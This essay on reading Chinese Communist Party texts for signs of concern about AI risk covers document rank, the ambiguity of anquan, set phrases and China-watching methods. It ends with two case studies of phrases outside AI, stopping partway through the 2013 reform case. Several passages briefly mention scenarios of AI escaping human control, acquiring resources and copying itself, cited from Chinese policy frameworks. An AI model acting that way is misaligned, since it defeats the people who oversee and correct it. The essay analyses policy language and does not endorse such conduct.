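# Reading single lines in Chinese Communist Party documents as evidence of concern about AI risk

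## The documents, the word anquan and the question asked of them

In July 2024 the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party adopted a reform programme with one clause calling on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Foreign readers interpreted the clause differently. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) read it as the clearest signal yet that Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, takes seriously the people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, thought it significant but could not tell which dangers the leadership had in mind. Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) translated the same words as an "AI security supervision system", which sounds more like a defence against hackers.

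Party documents on other subjects sometimes include a sentence or half a sentence on AI safety. Outsiders see almost nothing of how Chinese leaders deliberate, so Western analysts rely on these lines when they argue about whether Beijing takes AI risk seriously and whether it would ever agree to limits. To judge such a line as evidence, a reader needs to know what kind of document it appears in, what its word for "safety" (anquan) means there, and what question the analyst is using it to answer.

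### The documents, from the top down

The Party ranks above the Chinese state. It sets policy, and the State Council (the cabinet), the ministries and the National People's Congress (the legislature) carry it out. The Party's highest body is the Party Congress, which meets every five years and appoints the Central Committee. The full Central Committee normally meets once a year, in a session called a plenum. Between plenums, the Politburo, which has some two dozen members, and its smaller Standing Committee act in the Central Committee's name.

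At each Party Congress the general secretary delivers a political report, and no Party text ranks higher. He delivers it on behalf of the outgoing Central Committee, and Miller, in *How to Read Xi Jinping’s 19th Party Congress Political Report*, warns against reading it as a personal speech. A drafting group works on the report for nearly a year, and officials down to provincial level review the drafts and propose several thousand changes. Rival camps bargain until they agree on phrases general enough for each to interpret in its own way. Miller still thinks the wording deserves close attention, because the drafters choose it very precisely even where its practical meaning is obscure. Snape, in *20th Party Congress Report Crash Course*, cautions that under Xi, officials debate within the bounds of agreement with him, whether genuine or performed. The consensus behind a recent report may therefore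 be weaker than the drafting process suggests.

The Decision, the full text that a plenum adopts on its main subject, ranks next. Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, describes how a central document is usually produced, following the scholar Wu Guoguang, who once worked inside the system. The leadership picks and instructs a drafting team. The team researches and writes the document, leaders and other interested offices comment at length, and the body with authority over it, typically the Politburo, approves the result.

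The Party has published figures on how it drafted the Decision of July 2024. In *Explanation of the Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party*, Xi (2024) says that he headed the drafting group, that the group made 221 changes after studying 1,911 suggestions, and that the Standing Committee and the Politburo held five meetings in total to review drafts. Xinhua's *The formulation of the CPC's landmark reform resolution* (2024) adds that the early research covered 38 subjects and involved 55 central departments and agencies. At the plenum, members proposed another 205 changes. The Standing Committee made 25 revisions on the last evening, and two more followed the next morning.

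Outsiders cannot check these figures. If they are roughly right, a clause in the Decision passed review by a great many people, which gives it some weight as evidence. But ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* counts 300 reform measures in the fifty-page text, and a clause can also pass review because no reviewer cares enough to dispute it.

The date also matters when an analyst quotes a plenum. The China Studies Centre's *Third Plenum of the 20th Central Committee* explains that a communiqué usually comes out first and the fuller text some days later. For this plenum, the dates were 18 and 21 July. The fuller text is titled "Resolution" in the official English translation, but most foreign specialists call it the "Decision".

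Wang puts five-year plans in the same top group as Congress reports and plenum communiqués because leaders approve all of them collectively. A plan appears in two steps. For the 2021–2025 plan, the Party published the Central Committee's proposals in November 2020, and the State Council's outline followed in March 2021.

Readouts, the official news reports of closed meetings, rank below these adopted texts. The Politburo meets about once a month and can make decisions at these meetings. Miller cites its eight-point decision of December 2012 on officials' conduct, which set off a Party-wide discipline campaign. Politburo study sessions have a different purpose. An academic or government expert lectures the members, they discuss the subject, and Xi speaks. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025) describes the sessions as semi-regular. According to ChinaTalk,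 they last about two hours and cover a topic that the general secretary considers a priority. The choice of topic is therefore evidence in itself, and sometimes better evidence than any single sentence in the readout.

Ministries and their expert committees are at the bottom, and they publish on no fixed timetable. Their texts differ a good deal in legal force. Regulations from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, are binding on companies, but the AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 is voluntary. It came from TC260, a committee under the same regulator that works with industry experts on technical standards, and China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) describes it as a roadmap or even a wishlist for the industry. Still, the framework is far more detailed than any plenum document would be. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes its second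 version as pairing specific risks with technical countermeasures. Analysts usually find details about a particular danger in documents from this level, though the top leaders may never have read them.

The high-level texts are addressed first to the officials who must carry them out. Wang describes two channels, an internal one (neibu, 内部) where officials may argue and an open one (gongkai, 公开) where the Party publishes what it has settled. Foreign analysts mostly see the open channel and are usually not its intended readers, but the Party sometimes addresses foreigners too. Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the theme of the 2024 plenum would send a strong message to listeners at home and abroad.

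### Why a readout is not a transcript

Editors left much of the 25 April 2025 study session on AI out of its readout, which takes a few minutes to read. Xinhua reported that Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave a presentation and made recommendations, and that the Politburo members listened attentively and held a discussion. It printed none of the recommendations or the discussion. The rest of the readout summarizes Xi's speech, in paragraph after paragraph opening with "Xi Jinping emphasized" or "Xi Jinping pointed out".

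Some speeches reach the public only in this form. Snape could not find the full text of an important address that Xi gave to senior officials in July 2022, so she reconstructed it from state television, Xinhua and a series of articles in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper. Editors also choose when to publish. Xi met non-Party figures on 20 May 2024 to hear their views on the draft Decision, and Xinhua's *Opinions of non-CPC personages on key reform resolution sought at symposium* (2024) disclosed the meeting on 19 July, the day after the plenum closed.

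So a sentence in a readout is fairly good evidence that the leadership wanted officials to read it at that time. The absence of a sentence proves much less, because the readout would look the same whether Zheng had spent half an hour on AI systems escaping human control or never raised the subject.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word anquan (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". English speakers usually use "safety" for accidents and "security" for attacks, so a translator has to choose between them. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a draft law by a group of Chinese legal scholars and has no official standing. In its English version, Article 4 has the state assure the "safety" of AI, while Article 8 obliges developers and users to protect AI "security". The translator warns in a note that both words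 stand for anquan and were chosen case by case.

Translating anquan as "safe" or "secure" can change what a sentence appears to be about. For years Party leaders have called for AI that is "anquan, reliable and controllable". If anquan is translated as "safe", the phrase could come from a researcher worried about machines that ignore their instructions. Sheehan judged from the context that the leaders meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. The two senses are easily mixed, as in the April 2025 readout. In one passage Xi wanted AI to be safe, reliable and controllable; in another, on high-end chips and basic software, he wanted an "autonomous, controllable" system of Chinese hardware and software. Both passages use the same word for "controllable" (可控), which in the passage on chips plainly concerns dependence on foreigners.

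The term "safety evaluation" can also mislead. The Cyberspace Administration's early rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required companies to carry out anquan evaluations. Sheehan explains that the purpose was to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' economic and social rights. A Western reader might instead picture engineers testing whether a model can help to build a weapon.

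Four meanings need to stay apart when anquan appears next to AI:

- **Content security** is the control of politically sensitive or otherwise forbidden material. TC260's standard on "clean" training data, with sensitive political content removed, belongs here.
- **Cybersecurity** is the protection of networks, data and the models themselves against intrusion, leaks and tampering.
- **Public safety** concerns large-scale physical or social harm, of the sort that governments handle with disaster relief, food inspection and epidemic control.
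- **Loss of control** is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

Western researchers use "frontier AI risk" to mean large-scale harm from the most capable systems, which spans several items on this list. It includes both loss of control and people using AI to mount cyberattacks or make weapons. Chinese drafters often put the whole range under one heading. TC260's 2024 framework covers data protection, tampering, threats to "ideological security" and the possibility that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. China Media Project notes that this last scenario comes as a final flourish on a long list. An analyst could quote it accurately and still misrepresent the committee's main concerns. Where the context does not settle the meaning of anquan, Sheehan's "safety/security" is the most faithful translation, though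 a clumsy one.

### Five questions for one line

Much of the quarrel over these lines comes from people asking them different things. Five questions cover most of it:

1. Have the leaders noticed a risk?
2. Which risk do they mean?
3. How does it rank against development?
4. Will they act on it at home?
5. Would they cooperate on it abroad?

Noticing is the easiest to establish. When Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", he clearly saw some danger, but he did not say there which one he meant. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him as telling the World AI Conference in July 2026 that "we" must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". That wording specifies the risk, however anquan is translated.

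A document may name a risk and still rank it low. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that advanced AI could escape control, but rated the problem a medium-to-low governance priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Chinese policy advisers also like to quote an old Party saying, which Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". On that view, a slower AI programme is itself a security risk. Different parts of the state also rank risks differently. The Economist reported in 2024 that the industry ministry wanted researchers to test models for threats to humans, while most security officials thought falling behind America was the greater risk.

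Domestic action needs an office with a task and the power to carry it out, and a call for a "system" specifies neither the task nor the power. The 2024 Decision is more specific elsewhere. NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024) finds seven laws in it that the legislature is to write or amend by 2029, or at least take up by then, and none of them is about AI. This is not strong evidence of indifference, since NPC Observer expects other state bodies to carry out many of the measures on their own. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the clause alone whether to expect a statute, a technical standard or very little.

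Western readers often care most about whether China would cooperate with other countries on AI risk, which is the question the documents' wording addresses least directly. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risk at a British summit in November 2023. Sheehan points out that the declaration placed no new requirements on anyone, and that Chinese officials also signed because they feared being shut out of international rule-making. MIRI, an American research group that warns of human extinction from AI, presents its collection of Chinese statements as evidence of a desire to coordinate. Some of the statements do bear on this, such as Xi's call in the same 2026 speech for "a consensus-based global governance framework". But a government can fear losing control of AI and still refuse inspectors, or it can want a part in writing international rules without much fear of AI. Even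 a plain warning about the danger therefore does not show whether a government would accept limits on its own laboratories.

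## How China watchers read Party language

An outsider has to know how the Party uses set phrases on any subject before learning anything from one line on AI. Scholars have studied this since the 1950s, when Li Chi of the University of California began to catalogue the vocabulary of Chinese Communism. American intelligence analysts took up the same work. They reasoned that because the Party controlled the press, the press would reflect its priorities.

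In *The Art of China Watching*, a 1975 CIA essay, Solin called the work imprecise but often the only way to follow political events as they unfolded. Her rule of thumb was that everything Chinese propagandists said was deliberate, though they rarely said it directly. When they published articles attacking the Italian film-maker Antonioni in 1974, analysts in Washington felt certain that the articles mattered but could not agree on why. Chinese officials abroad did not know either. One asked another what the attacks were about and was told that Beijing had not explained them.

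Lazlo Ladany, a Jesuit priest, did similar work in *China News Analysis*, which he edited until 1982, relying mostly on Chinese newspapers, documents and radio broadcasts. *China Watching in the 'New Era'* (Parton, 2022), a guide based on a long career in the British diplomatic service, credits him with describing China accurately while others believed propaganda about Mao. His last issue listed ten rules for his successors. One was that words mean different things in a Marxist society than elsewhere, and the last was "Above all, read the small print."

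The method later went out of fashion. Alice Miller practised it both as an academic and in the intelligence community. Wang reports her explanation that American researchers could by then meet their Chinese counterparts, and that much of the growing Chinese press had little analytical value. The method was also laborious. Drawing on Miller, Wang says that analysts must read official speeches widely and remember their wording for a long time, because the evidence usually lies in a small change from one text to the next. Wang wants to revive the method because Xi has closed off other sources and tightened control of the press. Solin complained that the Party's newspaper had once printed two contradictory articles on one subject in the same issue, but Wang thinks that the press now gives a clearer signal.

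### From internal argument to public phrase

The internal channel (neibu), where officials may argue, consists of papers that offices, schools and newspapers each circulate to their own lists of readers. Wang compares these papers to documents the American government marks "for official use only". Formally secret documents carry more authority, but he leaves them out because outsiders know so little about them. A neibu paper does not commit the Party to anything. Once the leaders agree, the propaganda system releases the result through the open channel (gongkai), which includes Party newspapers, state television and published decisions.

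The leaders often sum up what they have agreed in a tifa (提法), a fixed formulation that officials are to repeat word for word. In 1986, for example, a Party research group agreed on the outline of a political reform and then spent two days debating what to call it. It settled on "building a socialist democracy", and the phrase went into the next Party Congress report. Tifa can also originate below the leadership. In 2016 Xi called on the armed forces to become a "world-class military", and Wang thinks it very likely that the phrase came from air force theorists, who had been writing about a "world-class air force" for several years.

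Many political slogans are not tifa. Wang gives four signs that a phrase is one, though he considers identifying tifa an art rather than a science.

Officials repeat a tifa, or set political phrase, verbatim because it carries a political judgement. In 2019 a department head at the Central Party School, which trains officials, explained to a student why it was wrong to say that the Party had changed "from a revolutionary party to a ruling party", a phrase two former general secretaries had used. The approved wording was several times longer, and the department head claimed that anyone who shortened it broke Party discipline. Snape, whom Wang cites, reads the correction as a shift in policy, with the Party again presenting itself as revolutionary as well as governing. Most English readers would have taken the short version for a harmless paraphrase.

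A tifa also has a clear source of authority, which for national policy is the Central Committee, usually through a document its members adopted together. Military services and local Party committees can coin phrases for their own work, but Wang advises caution with these until a higher body endorses them.

Wang does not count a phrase as a tifa unless it also reaches the officials who are supposed to act on it. Party rules require every committee to hold study sessions, and ordinary members must attend at least one a quarter. These sessions regularly cover new tifa.

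Finally, a tifa often joins two competing aims and orders officials to pursue both. This follows from Marxist theory, in which history advances by resolving contradictions. The verb tongchou (统筹), "to plan as an integrated whole", signals such a pairing. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Party called for an integrated approach to controlling the epidemic and developing the economy. An analyst who quoted only the half on the epidemic would have made the leaders look readier to sacrifice growth than they claimed to be. Analysts can easily make the same mistake with a line that pairs AI safety/security with AI development.

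By these criteria, a line on AI can have the leadership's full authority without being a tifa. Whether the July 2024 clause became one depends on whether officials kept repeating its words.

### Who repeats it, and where

Officials respond to a tifa with biaotai (表态), declaring where they stand. They show support for a leader's phrase by repeating it in their own speeches and articles. An official who dislikes the phrase can leave it out or promote another, though open opposition has been very rare since Jiang Zemin's time as general secretary, which ended in 2002.

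Wang treats biaotai as the response to tifa, and he looks for places where that response fails. By his account, the 1978 plenum replaced Mao's view that the age was one of "war and revolution" with the phrase "peace and development". But leaders kept disputing the change, and the new phrase did not enter a Congress report until 1987. An analyst who read only the 1978 text would have thought the matter was settled nine years before it was.

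The *People's Daily* is the most authoritative place for a new tifa to appear. Its editorials (社论) rank highest, followed by commentator articles (评论员), and both carry views that the Central Committee has approved. Ordinary signed articles rank below them. The paper also uses pen names. "Ren Zhongping" appears on especially authoritative editorials for general readers, while "Zhong Sheng" comments on international affairs, often in alarming terms. Xinhua and the *People's Daily* often reprint each other, but Xinhua tends to lead on government work and the *People's Daily* on ideology. Wang describes all these practices as tendencies, not fixed rules.

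A signed article can still be useful. In 2015 Qu Qingshan, who directed the Central Committee's office for Party history, explained how the leaders' language about national rejuvenation had evolved. He was almost certainly an authority on the subject, but he wrote under his own name in the *Beijing Daily*, which answers to the city's Party committee. Wang therefore classes the article as semi-authoritative, meaning that it gives the view of an influential person, probably one of several views that officials were considering. If a Chinese professor writes about loss of control in a Party newspaper, the article is good evidence that the subject is open to discussion, but much weaker evidence that the leaders have reached a decision.

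### Reading one line, step by step

Experienced readers differ over details, but their advice fits together in roughly this order.

1. Fix the exact Chinese wording. Parton recommends comparing the Chinese and English versions of official texts, which quite often differ. One verb can matter. In the 1970s some provinces said that the army should "obey" the Party, while others said that it should "respect" the Party. Solin guessed that the officers in the "obey" provinces were more willing to submit.

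2. Establish the source's authority. This means asking who adopted the words, which is different from asking who wrote them. Zhao (2025), in *Ghostwriters of Reform*, recalls giving the lecture at a Politburo study session in 2006. He also had to draft the speech that the general secretary would deliver afterwards. One case from 2006 does not prove that this is still the practice. But when a readout quotes Xi on a technical subject, an expert may have supplied the sentence and Xi may only have approved it.

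3. Compare the line with earlier versions. Parton warns that words which sound new may also appear in last year's report or in a speech from a decade ago. China Media Project's *The Tea Leaves of Xi-Era Discourse* (2017) finds a close forerunner of Xi's saying that the Party leads everything in the Congress report of 1973. The opposite mistake is to assume that familiar words have kept their meaning. Solin's example is the "three-in-one combination", a rule for staffing local government. It first meant experienced officials, soldiers and ordinary workers or peasants. Later, after the army had fallen from favour, it meant old, middle-aged and young officials.

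4. Note its place in the document. The heading above a line often settles what the line is about, which is particularly helpful with a word as broad as anquan. A new heading is itself evidence. The 2022 Congress report was the first to give national security a section of its own, where earlier reports had treated it under defence, political reform or Party building. Parton also suggests going straight to the passage that admits to problems, since it usually reveals more than the list of achievements.

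5. Read the authoritative commentary, meaning the study guides, explainers and leading articles through which Party bodies tell officials how to understand a document. Center for Strategic Translation's *How to Read a Party Congress Report* points out that even many Party members miss the changes in a new report, so Party-affiliated experts write guides to them. It translates one by Chen Xiangyang, who traces each slogan to its first use and draws meaning from slight changes in phrasing. Chen concludes that state security has never been so central to the Party's planning. He also directs a research centre that draws its money and staff from China's main intelligence agency, so he had an interest in that conclusion.

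6. Watch who repeats it, and how exactly. Before Mao's chosen successor Lin Piao fell in 1971, many provinces said that Mao had founded the army and Lin commanded it. Others said that Mao had done both. Solin could see in hindsight that Lin's authority was already slipping. She could not tell whether those provinces were expressing their own discontent or following instructions from Lin's enemies in Beijing.

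7. Look for action. By early 2022, Parton had seen Beijing announce a property tax several times in a decade without making progress on it. Even a formal order may come to nothing. In 1974 a central directive invited people to bring their grievances to Beijing and put up posters naming officials. Those who did so met the police, who tore down the posters and jailed some of the writers. The campaign then went on as if the directive had never existed.

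*The Party Congress Test* (Mattis, 2019) proposes a minimum standard for any claim about Beijing's intentions, which is to check it first against the latest Party Congress report. Mattis applies this to the common view that China wants to dominate its region but not the world. In the official English text of the 2017 report, he finds 33 uses of "region" and its variants, only one of which refers to anywhere outside what the Party considers China. He also shows how the report arranges ideas in layers, so that a slogan about diplomacy serves a larger goal and has particular policies beneath it. He compares such a report to the blueprint of a house, which shows how many cars will fit in the garage but not who will sleep in which room.

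His test is a good guard against building a theory of Chinese intentions on one obscure remark, but it works less well for AI because the latest report, from 2022, came out about a month before ChatGPT. If that report gives little support to a claim that leaders are concerned about AI, they may have become concerned afterwards. Because AI changes so quickly, analysts have to rely more on the plenum texts and study sessions between Congresses.

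### Why word counts mislead

Several analysts counted the words in Xi's October 2022 report to the Party Congress. Anquan ("security") appeared 91 times, up from 54 in the 2017 report, and some of the analysts inferred that security had gained importance relative to subjects such as diplomacy. Wang objects that repetition within one speech doesn't show that a tifa (an official set phrase) has gained importance, which happens when it spreads through many documents and officials take it up.

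David Bandurski's *Buzzword Babble* (China Media Project, 2022) shows that such word counts mix different meanings. A search of the 2022 report for minzhu, "democracy", finds "democratic centralism", a Leninist principle that in practice means central control, and "the democratization of international relations", which is about reducing American dominance. Another match comes from two adjacent words, where the last character of "people" and the first character of "main" together form minzhu. The count for anquan likewise includes workplace safety and secure supply chains.

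Bandurski grants that the rise in anquan was mildly revealing, but counts whole phrases instead. "National security" appeared 60 per cent more often than in 2017, in a report of nearly the same length. He also found new compounds, such as "system security", which refers to preserving the regime. The analysts who counted the single word were right that security was mentioned more often, but their count could not show which kind of security.

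Phrase counts are more useful when they cover many years. China Media Project's *Watchwords* (2012) tracks "intra-party democracy" in the *People's Daily* back to 1949 and finds a peak in 1956, the year Khrushchev denounced Stalin's personality cult. Specialists also compare keyword frequencies between reports, as China Leadership Monitor did with the 2022 report and the two before it. Mattis's figures for "region" are persuasive mainly because he checked what each use referred to.

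In October 2012 the *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, told readers not to interpret the leadership's intentions by counting words. Wang reports that it was worried officials would think a subject unimportant because it had too few mentions, and would then carry out policy badly. The warning supports taking a single line on AI seriously, since a subject mentioned once may still matter. It also counts against concluding, from a later rise to twenty mentions of AI safety/security, that concern has grown twentyfold.

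### How far to trust the method

Party prose is so repetitive that some readers doubt it contains any information. The sinologist Simon Leys compared reading it to "munching on rhinoceros sausage" and described it as a secret language full of riddles. In a panel published by the Center for Strategic Translation as *Understanding China's Establishment*, Jude Blanchette, a China specialist at the think tank CSIS, said he hated Leys's passage and argued that a secret code would be a very stupid way to run a political system. The moderator, Tanner Greer, compared Party documents to military manuals, which are full of acronyms but which a 19-year-old Marine must be able to understand. The Party has more than 90 million members, and its instructions have to make sense to an official in rural Gansu.

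Repetition also makes changes easier to spot. Parton thinks foreigners should have seen the tighter controls of the Xi years coming, because a 2011 plenum had already called for building socialist values into the whole of citizens' education. The example is fair, but Parton chose it with hindsight. A proper test would also count the announcements that led nowhere, and nobody quoted here has done that.

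Biaotai raises a more serious doubt, because officials have to repeat the phrase whether or not they believe it. A local official told the sociologist Xueguang Zhou that a report to one's superiors was no good unless it mentioned their designated projects, however much work one had actually done. Xi has complained about officials who merely memorise tifa, and a writer in the *Study Times* urged officials to oppose "false loyalty". Wang can answer that his method needs only public compliance, since he looks for refusals to comply. That answer works for detecting disputes at the top, but it does not support his further assumption that officials who repeat a phrase will also push the policy forward. If a provincial government repeats a sentence on AI oversight, that alone is poor evidence that anyone there is overseeing AI.

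Silence is even harder to interpret. In July 1973 the Party's anniversary passed without a major article in the Beijing press, so many American analysts rejected a report that a Party Congress was coming. The Congress met the next month. In 1975 the New Year editorial did not mention the National People's Congress, which then met secretly two weeks later. Solin presents both cases as criticism of her own profession. More recently, outsiders began to speculate about the downfall of Li Zhanshu, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, after he missed important meetings for two weeks. Parton thought this overdone, since the committee's seven members, all men in their sixties, could hardly stay in perfect health for five years.

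Some silences do mean something. The phrase "political reform" appeared in all seven Congress reports from 1987 to 2017 but not in the 2022 report. Bandurski considered its absence the most telling feature of that report, and his inference is strong because the phrase had been used so consistently. Wang adds that analysts may be able to interpret a silence only after it ends. His example is the phrase "integrated approach to development and security". An analyst in 2014 could not have known that Xi's colleagues were resisting his proposal, because the evidence came only in 2020, when they finally took it up. Few phrases on AI have been in use long enough for their absence to be strong evidence.

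Jessica Batke and Oliver Melton make the broadest criticism in *Why Do We Keep Writing About Chinese Politics* (ChinaFile, 2017), where they charge analysts with claiming to know more than they do. They imagine three men standing behind unmarked boxes. Two lift their boxes, and the third touches his but does not lift it. He may be weaker, his box may be heavier or contain a bomb, or he may never have meant to lift it. Someone who sees only the movements cannot tell which explanation is right.

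Batke and Melton's main example is the Party's decision to call Xi its "core". Most observers read this as a victory over rivals, but they argue that the leadership may have agreed on the title together, to discipline the lower ranks or to present a strong leader in difficult times. They ask analysts to state their assumptions and to keep every explanation that the evidence does not rule out. They also doubt that the press still shows who disagrees with whom, as it sometimes did under Mao and Deng. So the control that Wang thinks makes the Party line a clearer signal also hides the disagreements behind it.

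Batke and Melton mainly criticize claims about factions and personal power. They accept that official media give rich insight into the Party line, and that close reading can reveal a change in policy concepts, as when "social management" became "social governance" in 2012. Wang claims little more for the method. He thinks it shows what the Party tells itself it is doing and why, but rarely what it will do next. He includes himself among the analysts who have made mistakes, and cites an October 2022 Bloomberg article which suggested that Xi might drop the slogan "development first", though Xi kept it with slightly different wording.

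Blanchette raises a related problem that the method cannot solve. Few people translate Chinese documents, and he has seen some of them pick out a single text because it supports the story they want to tell. A collection of encouraging lines on AI has the same weakness, because the lines were chosen for being encouraging. Even if every quotation is accurate, a reader still needs to know what the collector left out.

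Suppose an analyst finds a single new clause on AI safety/security in a plenum text. The leaders may have been thinking of losing control of AI or of content security. An agency seeking a larger role may have pressed for the clause, or the drafters may have wanted wording that foreign governments would welcome. The clause alone can't show which explanation is right. Commentary from people close to the drafting could rule some of them out, and so could a regulation that named the danger it was meant to prevent.

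## Two Party phrases outside AI and what became of them

The Party's phrases on AI are recent, and few have had time to succeed or fail. Older phrases on other subjects offer a better test. Xi needed six years to get the "integrated approach to development and security" (统筹发展和安全) from his speeches into the Party's main economic documents, and officials now apply it to AI. In November 2013, a plenum promised that markets would play a "decisive role" in the economy, which gave that phrase full authority from the start. Yet nearly ten years later, the legislature had not scheduled a property tax law that the same plenum had promised.

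### How security came to rank beside development

For most of the time since the late 1970s, Party leaders told officials that economic growth came first. Jiang Zemin gave this rule a fixed wording in 2002, when he called development the Party's top priority in governing the country. Wang shortens this to "development first" and finds some version of it in every Party Congress report since.

In April 2014 Xi introduced an "overall national security concept", which extended national security to fields such as the economy and society. In that speech and two others the same year, he used several phrases that gave security the same importance as development. He called development "the foundation of security" and security "the prerequisite for development", and asked for "equal emphasis" on the two and an integrated approach to them as "two major issues". He did not repeat the rule that development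 came first.

The Party's collective documents did not follow Xi. The October 2015 plenum communiqué kept development first and told officials to attend to security as well, without ranking it. The five-year plan of 2016 also put development first. The Center for Strategic Translation's *A Deep Study in Implementing Xi Jinping Thought* adds that many State Council officials never adopted the new phrases in these years, and that Xi went back to the older language in several major speeches.

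The change came in October 2020, when a plenum adopted the "integrated approach" in its proposals for the next five-year plan. Jie Dalei, an international relations scholar at Peking University, notes that the idea was not new by then. He explains in *理论视野下的安全与发展* that the change was significant because the Central Committee made the idea part of the guiding thought for economic and social policy and devoted a whole part of the text to it. In December, Xi lectured the Politburo on the subject at a study session. The State Council's plan of March 2021 gave the phrase a section of its own.

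Wang searched a database of Chinese newspapers for the phrase and found this:

| Year | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 1 | 0 | 0 | 47 | 54 | 40 | 655 | 1,594 |

The count fell in 2019 before rising sharply in 2020. Someone tracking the phrase in newspapers at the end of 2019 would have had no hint that the leaders were about to adopt it. The search may also have missed some early uses, because Xi's 2014 wording differed slightly in Chinese from the phrase Wang counted.

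Wang dates the Party's open endorsement to 2020. According to the Center for Strategic Translation, however, Xi's slogans had already entered the 2017 Congress report, though only in its section on national security. By the Center's account, the phrase did not move into economic planning, where it competed directly with growth, until 2020.

Wang infers that other leaders resisted Xi's proposal, though he admits that he does so only in hindsight. The Center for Strategic Translation suggests that Xi gradually replaced officials who owed their careers to other leaders, which fits Wang's account of a contest. But it also suggests that slower growth and the trade war with the United States may have changed the minds of officials who had favoured development. In that case, some of Xi's colleagues may have been persuaded rather than defeated. The Center relies heavily on Wang's earlier research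 for its history, so their broad agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

An analyst in 2016 could still have usefully concluded that Xi's new ranking of priorities was not yet Party policy. Xi was promoting it, but the documents his colleagues had adopted together did not contain it, and the analyst did not need to know why.

### What followed the adoption

On December 31, 2020, Chen Wenqing, then head of the Ministry of State Security, explained the phrase in the *People's Daily*. He compared development and security to the two wheels of a cart and wanted security work brought into the various sectors of national development. The Center for Strategic Translation considers his explanation self-serving because the change gave officials like him a larger role in economic planning. Chen joined the Politburo in 2022.

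That year the Party also sent its committees a 150-page manual on national security, with a chapter on the phrase. According to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security*, the manual's writers needed a whole chapter because so many officials struggled to apply the idea. The writers tied it most closely to self-reliance, meaning a larger domestic market and less dependence on foreign technology. They also used it to justify existing policies, such as reducing inequality and pollution. The Center cannot tell whether security was a real reason for these policies or an argument added later.

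The new role for security agencies and the push for self-reliance are real changes, but it is hard to say how far officials have put the phrase into practice, because almost any economic policy can count as integrating development and security. The leaders also did not abandon growth. Party writers have since called development the "first priority" (第一要务) and national security the "top priority" (头等大事), and they see no contradiction.

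### What the formula implies for AI

In October 2023 the government applied one of Xi's 2014 trial wordings to AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) urged all countries to put "equal emphasis on development and security". Officials have repeated the idea since. In November 2025 Li Mingzheng, a vice-minister of justice, told an internet conference in Wuzhen that development and security must advance in a coordinated way (China Daily, 2025), though his remark may be no more than biaotai, a public show of support for the Party line.

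The formula lets officials treat a more capable AI industry as a security measure in itself. The 2022 manual described China's dependence on foreign technology as the "Achilles' heel" of its economy and called innovation a matter of survival. Read this way, the saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security is consistent with the formula and applies it to a country that fears falling behind.

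The legal scholar Zhang Linghan used the saying as the title of an analysis, and according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), it captured how China's rules on generative AI changed in 2023. That April, the Cyberspace Administration published a draft that required companies to ensure that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which was effectively impossible. Scholars published objections, and companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version in July was considerably softer. The state's economic planning agency, which usually argues for growth, was the second of its seven signatories. The government also put off a comprehensive AI law.

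The leaders had adopted the formula in 2020, at the start of what the Carnegie Endowment calls a "crackdown era", when regulators tightened their control of technology companies and wrote the first rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. They kept it after late 2022, when ChatGPT and a weak economy led them to loosen regulation. The Carnegie Endowment explains both changes by the leaders' confidence in Chinese technology and the rate of economic growth. Even if that explanation is incomplete, no one could have predicted from the formula alone whether AI regulation would tighten or loosen.

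The wording has kept changing, and the formula now pairs "high-quality development" with "high-level security". A People's Daily (2025) article on the formula quoted the Politburo as saying in August 2025 that development must not come at the expense of security. A Chinese official who wanted limits on AI could accurately cite that sentence, and an opponent could just as accurately cite the older saying. The formula obliges officials to take some account of anquan, but it does not specify which danger to guard against.

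### The market's "decisive role"

At the 2013 Third Plenum, Party leaders promised that markets would play a "decisive role" (决定性作用) in allocating resources. They also promised to relax official approvals and let firms make their own investment decisions. Jamestown Foundation's *Economic Reform in the Third Plenum* described this as a major shift in attitude for a government that had always liked to intervene.

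Asia Society's *Executive Summary* notes that the 2013 Decision came with explanatory notes under Xi's name alone and set 2020 as the deadline for a broad range of reforms. The Decision contained little detail, which worried many observers, but The Moscow Times (2013) noted that the plenum also created a top-level group to coordinate and enforce the reforms.

But the communiqué also kept public ownership as the "main body" of the economy, and China Daily's *All-Round Reform* (2013) told readers not to expect the end of state-owned enterprises.

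Some early readers were cautious. In *Two Cheers for China's Third Plenum*, Nehru (2013) thought the meeting might prove pivotal in China's history if Beijing was serious about implementation. Bulloch reports that an analyst named Brown, reading the communiqué without its explanatory document, found little in it beyond political will at the top. Brown expected the next five-year plan to be the real "implementation document".

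The Asia Society and the Rhodium Group, a research firm, tried to measure the reforms' progress. Rosen (2014) sorted the reforms into nine policy areas and proposed statistics and other signs that outsiders could use to track each one. After a year, according to *Beijing reforms moving with 'purpose, urgency'* (He, 2014), the report described the reforms as "game changing" and dismissed the idea that Beijing was stalling for time. PBS (2014) pointed to smaller signs of change, such as a new willingness to let phone apps carry pollution figures and to let people sue industrial polluters.

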